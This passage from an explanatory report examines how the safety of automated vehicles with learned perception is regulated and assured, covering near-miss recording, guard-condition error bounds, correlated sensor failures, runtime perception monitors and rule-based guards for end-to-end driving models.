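Parts of this proposal are now law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers type approval for fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or areas and for automated parking. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the system's lifetime, including in new traffic scenarios, and report data from use to the approval authorities. The vehicle must recognise the limits of its ODD, such as fog, rain or missing lane markings, and stop safely when it reaches them. An amendment took effect in March 2026. It removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

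The 2022 text also lists events that the vehicle must record with the time, position and software version, including emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and system failures. For nearly all of them, the vehicle must first detect that something is wrong. If it fails to detect a pedestrian and she jumps out of the way, it may record nothing. Damm and Galbas would especially want to know about this near miss, but finding it would take another source, such as a roadside camera or a complaint from the pedestrian.

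Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further. Since a 2021 amendment, it has required the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data on conflicts, explicitly including near misses, and it lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority collect the data to monitor safe operation. However, near misses that the vehicle doesn't perceive are still hard to record.

A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, continuous monitoring and reporting, and on-board data storage among the requirements. One part of the package, Regulation 185, can't take effect before late January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

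According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Regulators have thus moved towards the permanent safety procedure that Damm and Galbas wanted, but much less towards a common catalogue that every vehicle has to pass. Manufacturers also collect and select much of the evidence, whereas Damm and Galbas wanted a public body to hold the pooled data.

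### Situations that nobody has recorded

A sceptic could object that this misses the real danger, which lies in the many situations that are each too rare to appear in any database. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, and each occurs in one situation in ten million. Together they would affect one situation in a thousand, but a database of a million situations would contain fewer than a thousand of the 10,000 kinds. The catalogue could include every hazard in the database and still lack nine tenths of the kinds that exist.

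Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI*, accept that developers can't foresee every situation and that nobody can fully eliminate the uncertainty of an open world. They think this part of the problem has little to do with machine learning, since a car with hand-written rules would meet the same surprises. They propose monitoring vehicles in the field, updating them when an assumption turns out to be wrong, and grounding the fleet in severe cases.

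Limiting the ODD removes some of the 10,000 kinds in advance. For example, a car that never drives at night won't meet a cyclist without lights in the dark. But a limit helps only if the car or its operator can detect when it applies. A car can detect heavy rain and stop, but a rule against "unusual objects" would need a detector for everything unusual.

Field learning has the advantage of scale. A fleet that goes through a billion situations meets each of the 10,000 kinds of hazard about a hundred times. If the cars fail in one of every hundred encounters, each kind causes one failure on average, and about 6,300 kinds cause at least one. Engineers who learn only from failures would find less than two thirds of the hazards, and only after more than 6,000 failures. If there were also ten recognisable near misses for every failure, nearly every kind would show up, and engineers could fix many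 of them before anybody got hurt.

So the reply to the sceptic depends heavily on near misses, which current recording rules capture only in part. It also depends on engineers fixing hazards faster than new ones appear. Even then, it is a promise that risk will fall over time, and it gives the authority little evidence for its initial decision on whether the car may drive.

### Combining numbers with judgement

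Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain why test results can't settle that first decision alone. In simplified notation, let $f(i)$ be 1 if the system fails on input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p(i)$ be how often that input occurs on the road. Testers want to know the true failure rate on the left, but they can only measure the rate on the right, over $n$ samples:

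$$\sum_i p(i)\,f(i) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(j)$$

Burton and Herd call the possible difference an "assurance gap". For a system as complex as a self-driving car, nobody can know $p$ perfectly. If the samples are representative, statistics can show how far the measured rate might be off by chance, but the claim that they are representative must be justified separately. In the ice example, the measured rate was very precise, but the samples were not representative.

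Those reasons are partly qualitative. Without a complete definition of a pedestrian, for example, developers cannot show by testing that the data include every relevant kind of pedestrian. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the detector to find all obstacles, human or not, which makes the definition less important. Developers can also restrict where the vehicle drives and add a component that flags inputs unlike the training data. But it is hard to show that such a component works, because the inputs it has to catch are rare and difficult to define.

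If experience in the field then confirms the argument's assumptions, the developer can make the case for looser restrictions. If it contradicts them, the operator may have to restrict the vehicles or take them off the road until there is a new argument.

A weakness of this approach is that experts can disagree about a qualitative claim, and the authority has no formula for deciding who is right. Burton and Herd concede that even methods for quantifying confidence in a safety case rely on subjective judgement. But the authority can check a written assumption. If the manufacturer states that ice is present in at most 0.1% of situations, one winter of field reports could prove it wrong.

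## How can a vehicle be safe when its learned perception makes mistakes?

Even a detector that has passed tests on perfectly representative data will sometimes overlook a person. In *Perspectives on the Validation and Verification of Machine Learning Systems*, a paper for a symposium at Stanford, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2018) proposed tolerating such errors by combining a statistical guarantee for the learned component with the architecture of the whole system and physical constraints.

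Suppose tests show that a detector misses a pedestrian in at most one image in a hundred. This statistical guarantee is far too weak for a car. But a pedestrian can't vanish in the tenth of a second between two images, so a tracking program can keep her on its list when the detector briefly loses her. A second sensor may also detect her. The vehicle can then be much safer than its detector. Martin Fränzle, Damm's colleague at Oldenburg, outlined the same idea in a talk for SafeTRANS. The abstract, *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, describes traditional safety mechanisms as a bridge between the performance of perception and the safety of the driving function.

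In the abstract of another talk, *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?*, Fränzle called our understanding of what causes perception errors and how they spread "fragmentary", and thought rigorous models of them were out of reach for the time being. His later work with Damm starts from measured error rates and leaves the causes aside.

### Percepts and guard conditions

*Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues, 2023), which Damm co-wrote, expresses part of the idea mathematically. A *percept* is a single judgement by the perception system, such as that there is a pedestrian in a particular cell of a grid laid over the car's surroundings. A *guard condition* is a logical condition on percepts that must hold before the vehicle may start a risky manoeuvre. The paper proves that a guard condition's error rate can be bounded using the error rates of its percepts, and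 that it can be far lower than those rates.

In the main example, a car comes up behind an obstacle and could swing out into the oncoming lane to get past. Its guard is

$$g = \textit{necessary} \wedge \textit{safe}$$

*Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024), a follow-up with the same main title that Damm did not co-author, defines its version of the two conditions in detail. *Necessary* holds if the car perceives an obstacle in at least one of ten cells ahead in its own lane. *Safe* holds if it perceives no pedestrian, car or motorcycle in the relevant part of the oncoming lane, which for motorcycles extends 60 cells ahead. Altogether, *Safe* requires 635 negative percepts.

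Many mistakes leave the decision unchanged. The car may misclassify a rubbish bin as a tyre, detect only half of the obstacle, or place it slightly too close, and still steer around it. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found some support for this on two public driving datasets in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They rated each phantom object by how much speed the car would lose and each missed object by how hard the car would have to brake, and they used another measure for swerving. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for danger. They chose the thresholds themselves, though, and even 7% of a detector's errors is a lot for a car that should almost never hurt anybody.

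To turn the intuition into a bound, Fränzle and his co-authors use two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the car recognises that a condition holds when it really does. The false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the car believes that the condition holds when it doesn't. (Fränzle and Hein print the second definition the wrong way round, but their calculations use the standard one.) For the guard as a whole, the proofs appended to the 2023 paper give

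$$\mathrm{FPR}(g) \le \max_{m} \sum_{l} \prod_{i} \overline{P}(l_i \mid m_i)$$

Here $m$ runs over the real situations in which the guard is false, and $l$ over the combinations of percepts that would make it look true. $\overline{P}(l_i \mid m_i)$ is the highest rate at which percept $i$ comes out as $l_i$ when the truth in its cell is $m_i$. For each situation in which the car must not swing out, an engineer adds up the probabilities of all the misperceptions that would make it do so, then keeps the highest total.

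The bound needs two assumptions. First, errors in different percepts must be independent given the real situation. Second, each percept's error rate must stay within known limits that depend only on what is in its own cell, whatever surrounds it. A pedestrian half hidden by a van is harder to detect than one on an empty road, so the limits must be wide enough for both.

Under these assumptions, the rule for a conjunction is simple. When both parts hold, the rates multiply:

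$$\mathrm{TPR}(\textit{necessary} \wedge \textit{safe}) = \mathrm{TPR}(\textit{necessary}) \cdot \mathrm{TPR}(\textit{safe})$$

If the car recognises 99% of real obstacles and 90% of clear lanes, it takes about 89% of its legitimate chances to pass.

Joining *necessary* and *safe* with "and" adds little protection in the most dangerous case, when there is an obstacle ahead and a car coming the other way. *Necessary* is then true, and the car will nearly always detect the obstacle, so whether it swings out depends almost entirely on whether it fails to detect the oncoming car. The protection has to come from within *safe*, where an oncoming car fills many cells and the perception system would have to miss all of them.

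### Six cells instead of one

Fränzle and Hein noticed that engineers can improve a guard without changing the detector. Suppose an obstacle on the road matters only if it fills at least six cells, because the car can drive over anything smaller. In the real world, "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are then true in the same situations. But errors affect the two conditions differently, since a single false alarm satisfies only the first.

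Their numerical example has 15 cells, and an obstacle fills exactly six of them. The detector reports an occupied cell correctly 85% of the time and raises a false alarm in 20% of empty cells. If all errors are independent, the chance that an empty road produces at least $k$ positive cells is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{15} \binom{15}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\, 0.8^{\,15-i}$$

The chance of missing a real obstacle follows from a similar sum. For each threshold, the formulas give:

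| Positive cells required | False alarm on an empty road | One real obstacle missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.00015% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

Going from one cell to six cuts false alarms to about a sixteenth, while detection of a single obstacle falls from almost 100% to 83.4%. The guard is now safer than perception in the sense that it raises false alarms less often than a single cell does and detects obstacles about as well.

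The 83.4% is less reassuring than it looks because it depends partly on errors. Six cells are occupied and six must be positive, so without false alarms the detector would have to get all six right, which happens only 38% of the time. In the rest of the successful detections, false alarms in the nine empty cells compensate for missed occupied cells. A better detector that never raised false alarms would therefore find the obstacle less than half as often at this threshold. Engineers would have to choose the threshold again after each retraining.

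Fränzle and Hein want software to make this choice. Some patterns of percepts, such as a single occupied cell, can't occur in reality, so an engineer is free to decide how the guard treats them. An optimisation program would make all these decisions at once. It would maximise the true-positive rate while keeping the false-positive rate below a limit set by society, or report that no rewriting of the guard can meet the limit. In the second case, the manufacturer would know that the detector isn't good enough.

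In its basic form, the method lists every combination of percepts, so each added percept doubles the list. Fränzle and Hein consider it impractical well beyond 20 percepts, and the overtaking guard has at least 645, counting the ten cells in the car's own lane. They propose grouping combinations that have the same probability, which works if many cells share the same error rates. When they published, an implementation was under way as a student project and they had no experimental results. The error rates in the example are invented. They support their claim that real detection can be poor in bad visibility by citing a 2017 comparison of image classifiers with humans, which is weak evidence about a car built in 2026.

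### Overlooking an oncoming vehicle

A high threshold for deciding that an obstacle blocks the car's own lane prevents needless swerves, but in the oncoming lane the dangerous error is to miss something. Suppose an oncoming vehicle fills six of the same 15 cells. The car overlooks the vehicle about 1.5 times in a million if one positive cell is enough to keep the car in its lane, but one time in six if six positive cells are required.

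With these error rates, the low threshold would also make the car classify 96.5% of clear lanes as occupied, so it would hardly ever pass anything. Making each cell more accurate has a limited effect when there are many cells. Even if each of the 635 percepts raised a false alarm only once in a thousand times, at least one would do so in 47% of clear lanes.

Engineers could look for a threshold in between, but its highest safe value depends on the smallest thing the car must not hit. A system that requires six positive cells won't detect a child who fills only one. The rewriting therefore works best for large objects and is least useful for protecting the most vulnerable people.

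According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (April 2026), planning software in general can't reliably avoid obstacles that perception has missed or misplaced without becoming overly cautious. The paper proposes fine-tuning the detector harder on the errors that matter most, such as placing a truck further away than it is. This improved both the detection of safety-critical objects and standard accuracy, so better training of the perception system can solve some of the problem.

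Fränzle and Hein also assume that the car can do something safer when the guard fails, such as braking behind the obstacle. This is usually true in town. A car at high speed on a motorway, however, may have no safe state within immediate reach, as Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues point out in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024).

### Errors that occur together

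The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that neighbouring cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein concede that this won't hold in practice, and leave the problem to future work. They still expect qualitatively similar effects, and even say that the benefit grows exponentially on a finer grid.

To test the second claim, we can split each of the 15 cells into four, so that the obstacle fills 24 of 60 cells, and require 24 positives. If errors are independent, false alarms on an empty road fall from 6.1% to about 0.03% and detection rises to about 92%, with the same camera and network. But the four small cells in each original cell are adjacent patches of the same image, processed by the same detector. If they are always right or wrong together, the guard performs exactly as it did with 15 cells. A real detector will fall somewhere between these extremes, and we would have to measure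 it to find out where.

A shared cause can have a larger effect than that. Suppose low sun blinds the detector completely in one situation out of a hundred, and the detector does slightly better than before in the other 99, so its average detection rate per cell is still 85%. The car then misses the oncoming vehicle in at least one situation out of a hundred, even with the threshold at one cell. That is more than 6,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independent errors.

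Researchers have found shared causes of this kind in real networks. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) examines, among other systems, a network that guides a taxiing aircraft by camera. The calculated probability of a system-level error was 3% when the whole run was bright and 55% when it was dark. Pooling the data from both conditions would have hidden this difference.

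Using several networks doesn't necessarily help. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), researchers drove towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. In the run at 25 miles per hour, their models all missed the sign, so a majority vote would have missed it too. Something similar happened in some simulated drives.

Different kinds of sensor share fewer weaknesses, and manufacturers already rely on this. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, the car brakes if at least two out of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the lidar (a laser scanner) misses once and the radar misses twice.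 If these failures are independent, the car fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Without assuming independence, showing this by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many.

The same 1,000 encounters can't justify the assumption. If heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the vote would fail ten times as often as calculated, and the sample would have a 90% chance of containing no such encounter. Werling and colleagues go beyond assuming independence by running designed experiments to find influences such as rain, which they then build into a model of the whole chain. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two separately would understate the risk. Their method goes further than the Oldenburg papers, but it works only for shared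 causes that somebody has thought of testing.

Redundant sensors offer no protection against some faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) first describes a case where redundancy helps, in which sunlight blinds a camera but the radar keeps measuring distances. Frozen or delayed data, however, can corrupt the vehicle's picture of its surroundings before the software combines the sensors' data. A calibration fault can shift everything a sensor reports by some distance while the sensor appears to work normally.

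Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed methods for reducing test driving and found that all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings. They concluded that no alternative could fully replace driving on real roads. For guard conditions, road tests would at least show how often cells fail together, the number the theory lacks.

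Errors also persist, as when the detector loses a person in a dark coat for several seconds. Fränzle and Hein expect correct percepts to last longer than false ones, so a guard could require agreement across several images. They have not yet included time in their analysis.

### Watching the detector at work

Since nobody can rule out shared failures in advance, many researchers try to detect them while the car is driving. A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks the perception system and raises an alarm when something seems wrong.

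The simplest kind of monitor compares sensors. Aslam and colleagues built one that uses the car's speed and steering to work out which area matters for safety, then checks whether the camera and lidar list the same objects there. They tested it on a model car in a laboratory. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a second monitor that looks for scenes unlike the training data. Its evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, with trials on public roads planned. Comparing sensors reveals when one of them misses a pedestrian, but not when both do, because their lists still match.

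Other monitors use the internal activity of a single detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict directly when a detector has missed a person. *TRIM* (2026) tracks the internal activity of a lidar detector over several frames, because failures often develop gradually as a person disappears behind an obstacle or a sensor degrades. On a public data set, this distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used single frames. Such monitors can catch errors that comparing outputs would miss, but like a learned check of the ODD, they may fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the detector.

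*EvoEye* (2026) monitors the whole driving system and predicts collisions. Its developers tested it in simulation on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It recognised more of the dangerous frames than the best earlier method, by 38 percentage points in motorway scenarios and 30 in city scenarios. The median warning was 4.2 seconds on motorways and 2.8 seconds in cities, which is long enough to brake in most city traffic. However, these results allow false alarms in 5% of harmless frames. A monitor that checked ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a car can't brake for all of them. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but it would shorten the warning time.

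### Driving models without a guard

All of this assumes that the car has percepts and guards to analyse. Many newer systems are *end-to-end* models, in which one large network turns camera images into a planned path. Such a network doesn't have to compute "there is a motorcycle in this cell" at any point, and its code contains no explicit guard for *necessary* and *safe*, so the Oldenburg theorems don't apply to it directly.

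Researchers have found no equivalent so far. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public work on these models reports better benchmark results but gives no formal guarantees. The survey says a practical system will probably need additional mechanisms to monitor or constrain the network. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that recent end-to-end methods lack such explicit safety layers. It also describes an established design that could supply one, in which a simple, verified controller runs beside the complex one and takes over when necessary.

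Several groups have constrained the network with explicit rules. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes SafetyNet, a rule-based layer that changes a planned path if it breaks traffic rules or is likely to end in a collision. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), a guard checks each driving command and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. The guard reduced critical collisions by up to 53% on a benchmark of unusual situations, without retraining. Engineers can also trace each intervention to a rule.

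That is a large gain from a small addition, though in the best case nearly half of the critical collisions remained. A rule against entering an occupied lane is also useful only if the guard has reliable information about whether the lane is occupied. That information consists of percepts with their own error rates, so the original problem returns, and the 2023 bound would apply again, along with its assumption of independence. If the guard gets its percepts from the network it supervises, it will probably miss any motorcycle that the network misses.

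Some end-to-end models also write out their reasoning before they act, which a monitor can check too. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses language models to judge whether the planned path matches the stated reasoning. Giving these judges the path in relation to the lanes, instead of as bare coordinates, raised their scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, on a scale where 1 means no missed mismatches and no false alarms. False alarms were still common. Some unsafe paths also matched the reasoning, as can happen when a model fails to detect a motorcycle, writes that the lane is clear and pulls out in front of it.
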